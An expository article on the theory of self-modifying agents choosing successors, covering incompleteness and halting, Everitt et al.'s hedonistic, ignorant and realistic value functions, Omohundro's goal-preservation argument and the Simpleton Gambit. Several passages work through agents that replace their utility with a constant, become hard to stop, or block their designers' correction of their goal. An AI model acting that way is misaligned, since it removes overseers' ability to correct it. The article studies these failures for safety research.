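# How Self-Modifying Agents Choose Their Successors

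## The problem, and the logic needed to state it

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change the rule by which it will make later decisions. Its successor is whatever acts after the present choice, whether that is a rewritten version, a copy or the same code as before. The theory of successor choice studies which successors an agent will pick, given its goals and foresight, and what it could know about a successor before handing over control. The theory borrows the model of an agent that maximises expected utility from decision theory. It also relies heavily on mathematical logic, because an agent that reasons about its own code is subject to the limits that Gödel, Turing and others found in the 1930s for theories and programs that refer to themselves.

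Suppose a program plays one game of chess a day on a public server and has permission to edit its own source file. It has drafted a copy of itself with a faster search routine, and today it can either install the copy or leave the file alone. If it installs the copy, the copy takes over all later games and inherits the permission, so it can in turn install a new version that it has written. The edit may also contain a bug, and the original program would no longer be running to correct it.

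Leaving the file alone is also a choice of successor, because some program will play tomorrow's game and the current code is one candidate. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, build this into their definitions, where an agent that does not modify itself takes an action that names its current policy as the next one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, compares each rewrite with keeping the current code, and credits the current code with any better rewrite it would later find.

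### Agents, policies and utility

Before adding self-modification, Everitt and colleagues set out the standard model of an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent senses at that step. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

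A policy takes the whole history as its input, so a program can learn from experience while following one fixed policy. It modifies itself only when one of its actions replaces that policy. A chess program that drops an opening after losing with it three times has not modified itself, because its policy included that rule from the start.

A utility function scores histories by how well they meet the agent's goal, here with a number between 0 and 1 at each step. (In reinforcement learning the score is simply a reward signal that arrives with the percept.) To add up the scores over an endless future, the agent multiplies each by a power of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later steps count:

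total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). The agent does not know how the environment will respond, so it also needs a belief, which assigns probabilities to percepts given the history and the action. The expected utility is the average of the total utility, weighted by these probabilities. A value function gives the expected future utility of a policy or an action, as the agent calculates it.

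Suppose the chess program scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and wins 60% of its games. It believes that the edited copy has an 80% chance of working, in which case it will win 90% of its games, and a 20% chance of hiding a bug that makes it lose every game. Installation takes a day, and that day's game is lost. Suppose also that the copy, once in place, never rewrites itself again. The copy then wins 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of its games in expectation, and three plans have these values:

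| Plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present code for good | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| Install the copy today | 6.48 | 0.72 |
| Play today, install the copy tomorrow | 6.43 | 0.96 |

With γ = 0.9, for example, keeping the code is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and installing the copy today is worth 0.9 × 0.72 × 10 = 6.48, all of it after the first day. The patient program replaces itself at once and the impatient one never does, though both have the same code, beliefs and definition of winning. A fair comparison has to include the delayed switch in the third row because an agent that keeps its code today can still install the copy tomorrow.

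The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the 80%. A real agent would have to estimate that figure, perhaps by testing the copy on a sample of games. It could instead try to prove that the copy plays at least as well as the original, which would replace the figure with certainty, to the extent that the proof can be trusted.

### What a proof can settle

A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. It has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus a scheme that allows proofs by induction.

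A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Both properties matter to an agent that acts on proofs. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "this rewrite raises expected utility" for every possible rewrite. A consistent but unsound theory may prove this of a bad rewrite, and the error is harder to notice because the theory never proves a contradiction.

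Agents that reason about proofs also need to express "provable in T", for a theory T, as a statement inside T. In 1931 Gödel showed how to do this by giving each symbol a number and then coding each formula, and each list of formulas, as a single number. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between two numbers, which a computer can check just as it can check whether x divides y. The language of T contains a formula for this relation, so "T proves A" can be written as the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of A, or Prov(A) for short. Whenever T proves A, it also proves Prov(A), because the proof of A supplies the number. Going from Prov(A) back to A is harder to justify, and Löb's theorem (1955) establishes when T can prove that Prov(A) implies A.

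Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns any consistent formal theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. In the language of every such theory there are statements that T neither proves nor disproves. Gödel constructed one, usually called G, for which T proves the following equivalence:

G if and only if not Prov(G).

If T proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), by the rule in the last paragraph, and "not Prov(G)", by the equivalence, so T would be inconsistent. Showing that T does not disprove G requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. Popular accounts often read G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this reading, because the construction guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth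 value, not that they have the same meaning.

The second theorem is that a consistent theory of this kind (with slightly more arithmetic) does not prove its own consistency. Let Con(T) be the statement "not Prov(0 = 1)". The argument above shows that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. Logicians can reproduce this argument inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

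A theory can be consistent without being sound. Suppose T is a consistent theory to which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies, and we add the false statement that T is inconsistent as a new axiom. The larger theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(T) in T, which the theorem rules out. But the larger theory is unsound, because its new axiom is false.

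A truth that one theory cannot prove can still be proved in another. Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom, for example, gives a stronger theory that proves the consistency of T, though not its own. The theorems also don't apply to some weak theories. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and a computer can determine whether any statement in it is true. But a theory in which an agent can reason about arbitrary programs is strong enough for the theorems to apply.

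### What a program can settle

A function is computable if some program calculates it. The program may run forever on some inputs, and the function has no value for those inputs. A computable function is total if the program halts with an answer on every input. This matters for an agent that vets its successors, because a test that never finishes would leave it unable to decide.

We would like such an agent to check at least that the new code will not hang, but no program can do this for all code. The proof goes back to Turing. Suppose a program H always halts and correctly determines whether a given program p halts on a given input x. We can then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite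 of what H outputs. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) describes the same trick for a closely related problem, using a machine that runs the supposed decider on the machine's own description and then does the opposite of the result.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but there is no general way to confirm that a program never halts. The halting problem is also connected to Gödel's first theorem. If a sound theory proved or disproved every statement of the form "p halts on x", a computer could decide halting by searching through the theory's proofs until it found the one that settled the question. No computer can decide halting, so every sound theory must leave some of these statements neither proved nor disproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* also covers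 Rice's theorem, which extends the impossibility from halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

### How code can contain its own description

An agent that considers replacing itself needs a description of itself to reason about, and at first sight its code has no room for one. A program that held a full copy of its own text would have to hold a copy of that copy, and so on without end. Programs that print their own text show how to avoid the regress. Here is one in the language Python:

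```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template under the name s. The second half fills the template's one slot, marked %r, with the template's own text in quotation marks, then prints the result (a doubled percent sign prints as a single one). The output matches the line character for character. The line can print itself without containing a complete copy of itself because it uses the template both as the pattern to print and as the text that goes into the slot.

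A program that has rebuilt its own text can do more than print it. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. For every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program q such that running q on any input r gives the same result as running p on the pair (q, r). Informally, a program can have access to its own code (Keller, 2010, *The Recursion Theorem*).

The proof uses the same trick as the Python line. It starts with a program b that turns any program x into a new program. On input r, the new program runs x on the text of x to get a result y, then runs p on (y, r). Let q be the program that b produces from the text of b. On input r, q first runs b on the text of b, which produces q. It then runs p on (q, r), as the theorem requires.

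Now let p be a program that takes the code of two chess players and estimates which is stronger. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that makes this comparison between itself and any rival it receives, and its construction is not circular. Schmidhuber needs the same fact for his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, because the axioms it reasons from include a description of the program that contains them. He answers the worry about circularity by pointing out that a program can include a routine that prints the program's own code. However, having its own code does not guarantee that a program can work out what that code will do, because the halting problem still applies.

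### How the subject developed

Schmidhuber published the first version of his design in September 2003. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published formal models in 2011 and 2012 in which an agent's actions can change its future program; in one of the 2012 models the environment can change it too. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent which rewrites itself only for a strict gain will leave its utility function alone. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that must prove their successors safe, and found that Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way for such an agent to approve a successor that reasons just as it does. Everitt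 and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument in 2016 and looked for the situations in which it fails.

The chess program faces three problems that recur throughout this work. First, it has to value the copy's future games, and it matters a great deal whether it uses its own idea of winning or the one the copy will have. Second, it needs grounds for trusting the copy, which may reason as well as it does or better, so it can't check each of the copy's moves in advance. Third, before deciding, it would want to calculate some things that no program can calculate.

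## A model in which each action selects the next policy

Everitt and colleagues' model treats an edit like the chess program's as part of an ordinary action. Each action consists of a world action, such as a chess move, which affects the environment, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. At step t the agent picks a pair (wₜ, pₜ₊₁), where wₜ is the world action and pₜ₊₁ is the name. A fixed rule ι turns names into policies, so the next policy is πₜ₊₁ = ι(pₜ₊₁).

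With each name replaced by the policy it stands for, the first three steps of a history are:

w₁ π₂ e₁ w₂ π₃ e₂ w₃ π₄ e₃

The initial policy π₁ does not appear, because it was in place before the first step. It chooses w₁ and π₂, and the environment returns the percept e₁. Then π₂ chooses w₂ and π₃ based on everything that has happened so far. A policy's index is the step at which it acts, which is one step after its predecessor chose it. If the chess program installs its edited copy on the first day, π₂ is the copy and π₃ is whatever the copy selects, with no further input from the original code.

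A policy is non-modifying if, after every history, it names itself as the next policy. If the only available name is the initial policy's, the agent can never switch to another policy, and the model reduces to the standard one.

Learning does not count as self-modification, even when it changes the program's stored data at every step. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. It adjusts an entry after each reward and usually picks the action with the highest value. The history determines every entry, so Everitt and colleagues count the whole procedure as one fixed policy. Switching to a version that never updates the table again would be a self-modification.

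### Why policies need names

Each action contains a name for the next policy, although including the policy itself would be simpler. A policy is a function from histories to actions, so if histories and actions contained policies, the set of all policies would have to be defined in terms of itself. A name avoids this because it is only a symbol. Everitt and colleagues say the natural choice is to use computer programs as names and an interpreter as ι. A policy can then select itself by giving its own name, much as a self-printing program refers to its own text.

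No set of names covers all policies, however. Suppose one did, and call it P. A history records which name the agent chose at the first step, so there are at least as many histories as names. A policy may assign any action to any history, and there are at least two actions, so the number of policies is at least 2 to the power |P|, where |P| is the size of P. Cantor's theorem then gives

number of policies ≥ 2^|P| > |P|

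for finite and infinite sets alike, so there are more policies than names.

We can also construct a policy that has no name. For each name p, there is a one-step history in which the agent made some fixed move, chose p and received some fixed percept. The new policy responds to that history with any action other than the one ι(p) would choose. It differs from every named policy on at least one history, so it has no name. Turing's argument about halting uses the same diagonal method.

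The problem arises because policies can see which policies came before them. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* uses a forerunner of this model in which a policy returns an action and the next policy itself, rather than a name for that policy. The policy's input is only the past actions and observations, so there are only countably many histories, and a set of policies as large as the set of real numbers passes the counting test.

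### Two forecasts of the same future

To predict its future, the agent needs probabilities for percepts, which its belief supplies, and a rule for which policy chooses each action. Everitt and colleagues define two probability measures over histories that differ only in this rule:

- **Realistic measure:** the action at step t is the one that πₜ chooses.
- **Ignorant measure:** the action at step t is the one that π₁ chooses, whatever policies the agent has selected since.

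Suppose the chess program wins 60% of its games, and on the first day it installs a policy that resigns every game and always selects itself as the next policy. Under the realistic measure, the chance of winning at least one of the next three games is 0. Under the ignorant measure, it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The history under the ignorant measure records that the program chose the resigning policy, but the choice doesn't affect later moves. For a non-modifying policy, the two measures are the same.

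### What the environment can notice

A function is modification-independent if it gives the same value to any two histories with the same sequence of world actions and percepts, even if the agent selected different policies in them. Everitt and colleagues assume that the belief and all utility functions have this property.

The assumption means that the utility function neither rewards nor penalises self-modification in itself. Penalising every rewrite would be an easy way to prevent dangerous ones, but it would also block useful ones, such as switching to faster code with essentially the same behaviour. A utility function that permits exactly the useful rewrites would be hard to write.

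Under this assumption, the agent's belief about its next percept cannot depend on which policy it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It fails for a robot whose rewrite damages its sensors. Suppose a robot drives one metre down a corridor while installing a new control program, and the installer overwrites the camera driver. If it had kept its old program and driven the same metre, its history would be identical once the policy choices were deleted. A modification-independent belief must therefore predict the same next image in both cases, although the camera returns a black frame after the rewrite and a picture of the corridor otherwise. The robot mispredicts what it will see even if it knows exactly which program it has installed.

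Treating "drive and overwrite the driver" as a world action only partly repairs the example. The history then records the damage, so the agent's beliefs can reflect it. But the agent chooses the two parts of an action separately, so in the model it can also choose the new program without the damage, which the real robot cannot do. The same problem arises for the chess program that must forfeit a day's game to install a copy. If forfeiting is a world action, the program can decline to forfeit and install the copy anyway.

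A world action can also force a change of policy, which never happens in the formal model. In one of Everitt and colleagues' informal examples of self-modification, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. Forbidding impossible pairs of world action and next policy would make the model more accurate, but their main safety proof relies on the agent being able to keep its initial policy whatever it does in the world.

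Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, adopt the same model and state its assumptions explicitly. They assume modification independence and also that the agent can make any rewrite at any time. They defend the second assumption as a worst case, since guarantees for such an agent also hold for one with fewer options. They add that an agent with a limited ability to change itself might still achieve almost any rewrite given enough time.

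Modification independence has a useful consequence for the policies that lack names. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues match each policy with a world policy, a rule that takes only world actions and percepts and returns only world actions. The two behave identically in the world, and they have the same expected utility under the realistic measure. (An observer who saw only the moves could not tell whether a program had rewritten itself after three losses or had always contained a rule for that case.)

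Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that an optimal world policy exists. The proof adds a new name, p\*, for the policy that always takes the optimal world action and then names p\* again. Adding this name enlarges the set of actions but creates no better policy, because every policy in the enlarged model matches some world policy, and none of those beats the optimal one. We can therefore assume that an optimal policy has a name and is non-modifying. The proof gives no program for this policy, so if the original names were programs, p\* may have to be something other than a program.

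### Changing the goal instead of the policy

In Everitt and colleagues' second model, each action consists of a world action and the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. A history now begins w₁ u₂ e₁ w₂ u₃ e₂. Their example is a chess agent that submits its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface. The bug lets the agent type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

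Modifying the utility function is mostly a way of modifying the policy, since we can treat each utility function u as a name for ι(u), an optimal policy for u. Utility functions here depend only on world actions and percepts, so the self-reference that made names necessary doesn't arise. The appendix proves that an optimal policy exists for each utility function, so ι is well defined.

The agent can select only policies that are optimal for some goal. In the standard setting every policy meets this condition, so the agent has no fewer options than before. For any policy π, we can define a utility function that is 1 when the latest action is the one π would have chosen and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly like π.

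The two models differ only in how the agent scores the future. If the agent judges later events by its present utility function, a new function matters only through its effect on the agent's behaviour. A hedonistic agent scores each later step by whatever utility function it will have then, so it can gain from changing the function even if its actions stay the same.

### When the environment runs the agent

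In all of these models, the agent alone decides what code it will run next. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent only proposes its next code, as part of its action, and the environment returns the code that will actually run, which may be different. The agent can therefore die, in the sense that the environment can replace its code with something that no longer pursues its goal. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. Utility functions in the model of Everitt and colleagues cannot express this goal because they do not take the agent's policies as input.

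An outside computer of unlimited speed still runs the code in that model. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, hand this job to the environment as well. The environment ρ gives the probability of each next state of the agent, written πₜ, given all the earlier ones. The value of a sequence of states is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible πₜ, and γₜ is the weight on utility at step t. The best agent is the first program π₁, of length at most l, with the highest V(π₁).

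Actions and percepts no longer appear in the formula, because they are now bits that the environment reads from the agent's memory or writes into it. The only choice in the formula is the designers' choice of π₁, and the environment computes everything afterwards. The limit l is the maximum number of bits the designers are prepared to write, and without it the best first program might be infinitely long. It applies only to π₁, so later versions may grow as far as the environment allows. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that a self-improving agent choosing its next version is in the same position as the original designers. Leaving its code unchanged is then one option among many, and the agent has to justify it as it would a radical redesign.

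Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of l cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, called its "heart", stays intact, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear.

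This approach can also change what counts as learning and what counts as self-modification. In a simpler model that Orseau and Ring use as an intermediate step, each policy takes only the latest observation as input. The agent must write anything older that it needs to remember into its next policy, so even ordinary memory requires self-modification. In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring study agents whose memory the environment can alter. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, always give their agent a complete and accurate history.

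An embedded model can include environments that react to the agent's code. For any given reinforcement learning agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reinforcement learning agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Modification independence rules out environments that treat two programs differently when they take the same world actions. Everitt and colleagues' model also cannot represent a shortage of computing power or memory, whereas in an embedded model the environment determines how much of each the agent gets.

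Embedding the agent in its environment removes the clear notion of a rewrite. The ignorant measure holds π₁ fixed while the record of selected policies changes, and a non-modifying policy selects itself as the next policy while acting on the world. Both definitions need a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Tětek and colleagues note that without one, it may not be possible to define self-modification. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, judge that the space-time model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory because it assumes so little. That criticism seems fair for the study of successor choice, because the formula ranks initial programs but implies nothing about which rewrites a good program would make unless we add assumptions about ρ.

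A later result gives a condition under which the agent can again be separated from its environment. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, consider an automaton that runs inside an environment like the Game of Life, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. They prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that can influence the internal ones over some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent, with a memory and a policy, interacting with a separate environment. A glider that reaches the internal cells by any other route breaks the condition. Even when the condition holds, the rules for updating the memory and choosing outputs are fixed, so any change the automaton makes to its internal cells counts as learning.

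## Which way of valuing a successor is safe

The best-known argument that an agent will not change its goals comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argues that goal-seeking systems of any design tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteract this. Self-improvement then leads a system to state its goals precisely. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same ideas, gives the example of a chess player that should also play checkers. It has to decide how much weight to give each game, and a utility function records those weights. Omohundro concludes that almost all systems will protect this function from modification.

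The argument for protecting the function has four premises:

1. The system picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It foresees how a change of goal would affect its later actions.
3. A version with another goal would work towards that goal and do less for the present one.
4. The system judges the change by the goal it has now.

If all four hold, the system expects to lose by changing its goal, so it avoids the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies this to a chess robot that someone wants to reprogram to play checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would make it play less chess.

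Premises 2 and 4 are easy to take for granted, and designers may build an agent that violates one without noticing. Everitt and colleagues define one type of agent that does not foresee the effects of rewriting itself and another that judges the future by the goals it will have then. They prove that Omohundro's conclusion fails for both.

### Three value functions

Comparing these agents requires a standard that stays fixed when an agent changes its goals. Everitt and colleagues use the expected total of the initial utility function u₁, where the policy actually in place at each step chooses the action. They assume that u₁ captures what the designers want.

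Let h be the history before step k, and let aₖ be the action, which includes the choice of the next policy or utility function. Let h′ be the history once the percept has arrived. Q(h, aₖ) is the value of the action, and V(h, π) is the value of taking the action that π selects after h. E is the average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and u is the utility function that the agent has when it makes the calculation. The three value functions are:

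- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, aₖ) = E[uₖ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- **Ignorant:** Q(h, aₖ) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- **Realistic:** Q(h, aₖ) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, πₖ₊₁)]

Each formula adds the utility of one step to the discounted value of everything that follows. The hedonistic agent scores the step with uₖ₊₁, the utility function the action installs. The ignorant agent scores it with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy π will choose all later actions. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but assumes that πₖ₊₁, the policy the action installs, will choose the later actions.

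Designers who picture an agent as outside its environment will typically build an ignorant agent, because in that picture no action can affect the agent itself. But an agent can know what a rewrite would do and still maximise the ignorant value function, because this knowledge protects the agent only if its value function uses it.

### Keeping the goal or setting it to 1

The chess agent described earlier can replace its utility function with the constant 1 by typing a command into a faulty interface. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it doesn't modify itself. The formal model lets it make today's move as usual while changing the function, so it still earns 0.6 today by the original function. From tomorrow, its successor assigns every position a utility of 1, so it has no reason to play well and earns only 0.1 per step by the original function.

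| Agent | Scores later steps by | Expects later moves from | Keep | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will then have | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it installs | 6 | 1.5 |

Keeping the function is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to all three agents. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after the rewrite, including today's, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent still uses the old standard and expects to keep playing as it does now, so it expects a total of 6 with or without the rewrite. The realistic agent expects 0.6 today and 0.1 per step from tomorrow, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.5.

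The rewrite is also worth 1.5 by the designers' standard, so the hedonistic agent loses 4.5 when it expects to gain 4.

### What goes wrong without foresight or a fixed goal

Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 14 generalizes the 10 in the table. A policy that always selects the constant utility function 1 has the highest possible hedonistic value after any history, whatever world actions it takes. This is because it scores 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no total can exceed that.

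Since any world action will do, the agent may go on playing good chess or may play terribly. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores and becomes hard to stop. In a milder case, it does not mind being shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. The outcome presumably depends largely on whether the new function still gives the maximum score to an agent that has been switched off.

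Better foresight would not make a hedonistic agent safe. The hedonistic formula assumes that the present policy makes all later choices, but Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for a version that predicts its successor's actions correctly. Such an agent knows that it will play worse chess after the change, but it gives this no weight because it judges the future by its successor's goals, which don't include playing well.

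Theorem 15 shows that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in which successor they select after one particular history, provided that utilities and all the policies involved don't depend on the record of past rewrites. The values are equal because the ignorant agent expects the same percepts either way, and expects its present policy to respond to them in the same way.

So an ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping its code and installing a program that resigns every game. Outside the formal model, a small advantage elsewhere could then lead it to damage itself. For example, if a rover can save a minute by driving over a rock that will wreck its computer, an ignorant rover considers the time saved but not the loss of its computer.

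Everitt and colleagues require an agent both to judge the future by its current utility function and to anticipate the effects of rewriting itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, summarises their results as showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent meets the first condition. That condition is too weak by itself, because the ignorant agent also meets it.

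### Why realistic agents choose good successors

Theorem 16 is the positive result. Suppose that beliefs and u₁ are modification-independent and that the initial policy π₁ maximises realistic value. Let h be any history that the agent can reach by its own choices, and let πₜ be the policy in place by then. The theorem gives

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value calculated with u₁. However many rewrites have taken place, the current policy acts as well by the original goal as the original policy would have done in its place.

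The proof is by induction on the time step. At the first step, π₁ chooses optimally by assumption. Suppose πₜ chooses optimally at step t, taking a world action w and selecting πₜ₊₁ as its successor. Suppose also, for contradiction, that πₜ₊₁ would respond badly to some percept e′.

The agent could instead have taken the same world action w and selected π₁ as the successor. By modification independence, each percept has the same probability under both options. If e′ arrives, π₁ does strictly better than πₜ₊₁, and after any other percept it does at least as well. The agent's beliefs give every percept positive probability, so selecting π₁ has strictly higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that πₜ chose optimally. So πₜ₊₁ responds optimally to every percept, and the same argument applies at the next step.

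Suppose the chess program considers a successor that resigns every later game if today's game is lost and otherwise plays just as the program does now. If the chance of winning today is 60%, installing the successor is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0) = 3.84, compared with 6 for staying the same. A defect that appeared only after a one-in-a-million percept would lower the value far less, but the realistic agent would still reject the successor, because the proof requires only that the successor's value be strictly lower.

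The guarantee does not cover histories that the agent's own choices rule out. Suppose the program always opens with the king's pawn, and a proposed successor plays perfectly except that it resigns if the record shows a different opening. The program never expects to produce such a record, so the flaw does not lower the successor's value, and the program may install the successor. Everitt and colleagues point out that such flaws should never affect what the agent does. That holds as long as the machine carries out exactly the actions its policy selects. If a hardware fault made it open with the queen's pawn, the theorem would no longer apply.

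Hibbard had proved a weaker result as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*. He assumed a constant discount factor, an environment with no access to the agent's code, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy always selects itself. If switching to some π′ were strictly better after some history, π′ would have to do better after some observation. There would then be an action and successor better than the ones the optimal policy picks, which is impossible because the optimal policy picks the best ones by definition.

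Hibbard defends the rule about strict improvement by asking why an agent should bother to change itself for nothing. His result depends largely on this rule, however. An ignorant agent sees every rewrite as a tie, so under the rule it never rewrites itself either, and Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents too. His proposition therefore cannot distinguish a safe value function from an unsafe one. It shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. A realistic agent may still rewrite its code, but only in ways that are no worse by its original goal.

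### What the agent protects along with its goal

A realistic agent values a correction by its designers in the same way as the faulty command. Suppose the designers realise that they gave the chess program the wrong goal and plan to correct it tonight. Measured by the old goal, the corrected program will score 0.1 per step, so letting the designers go ahead is worth 1.5, as before. If the program can block the correction by giving up today's game, it scores 0 today and 0.6 per step afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. It will therefore block the correction, because the calculation doesn't take into account that the designers are right about the goal.

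Everitt and colleagues accept, as a drawback of their design, that the agent will resist attempts to change u₁ if u₁ is wrong. Their model contains only changes that the agent makes to itself, so this resistance is an inference from the value function and not part of the theorem. But to resist, an agent needs little more than the ability to predict a correction and act against it. *The Veto Variable* goes further and argues that such an agent treats the people who specify and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape.

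A related problem affects designers who want the agent to learn its goal over time. Suppose they start the chess program with a function that counts wins, and plan to replace it after 100 games with one based on what its opponents say they enjoy. Switching would lower the program's score on the first function, so a realistic program will disable the update before it happens.

The problem arises only if learning changes the utility function. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed instead giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and having it assign each a probability based on what it has observed. All the learning then follows one fixed rule, much as a fixed policy can include a rule for dropping bad openings. A realistic agent has no reason to remove this rule, because its present goal already includes it.

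Exploration can disappear for similar reasons. Designers often make a learning agent act randomly now and then so that it does not get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Suppose the chess program plays at random on 10% of days and wins 10% of those games. Its expected score is then 0.55 per day, compared with 0.6 without random play. Removing the random play from tomorrow onwards raises its expected total by 0.45, so a realistic program may remove it.

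An agent that maximises expected utility experiments when it expects the information to increase its utility, but it makes that forecast with the same beliefs that the experiment would test. If the program wrongly believes that an unfamiliar opening always loses, it expects no benefit from trying that opening.

### When others can read the agent's code

Under modification independence, nothing outside the agent can respond to its code or its goal. In practice, other parties may be able to, and then an agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by adopting a different one. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes a poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an artificial general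 intelligence might change its utility function to bargain better or to resist blackmail. This would require others to observe the function at least partly. These agents foresee the effects of the change and judge it by their present goals. The weak point in Omohundro's argument is therefore the premise that a version of the agent with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one.

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, take this kind of trade to its extreme. In their Simpleton Gambit, a scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but only as intelligent as a stone. The operation has some chance of going wrong. For an artificial agent, the gambit is an environment that can read the agent's code and rewards it for becoming a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action. Orseau and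 Ring consider four agents modelled on AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, all of which value rewrites realistically. Orseau and Ring argue for their conclusions but don't fully prove them.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1, and the gambit offers it a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability, by the agent's beliefs, that the offer is genuine, and let r be its average reward if it turns down a genuine offer. Accepting is worth at least p per step. Refusing is worth at most (1 − p) + pr, even if every other possible environment pays the maximum. The agent therefore accepts whenever

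p > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the agent accepts if it is more than about 71% sure of the offer. This bound assumes a high value for refusing. If refusing earned 0.6 per step in every environment, being more than 60% sure would be enough.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility from reaching a particular goal once, so it accepts the gambit if becoming a simpleton is the only way to reach that goal. It may try other routes first, and each failure rules out the environments in which that route would have worked. It accepts once the environments in which the gambit works make up more than half of the remaining probability.

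The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments. In its version of the gambit, it would receive rich, complex observations if it became a simpleton and dull ones otherwise. The agent learns what it can from the dull observations, and accepts the operation when it has almost nothing left to learn without it.

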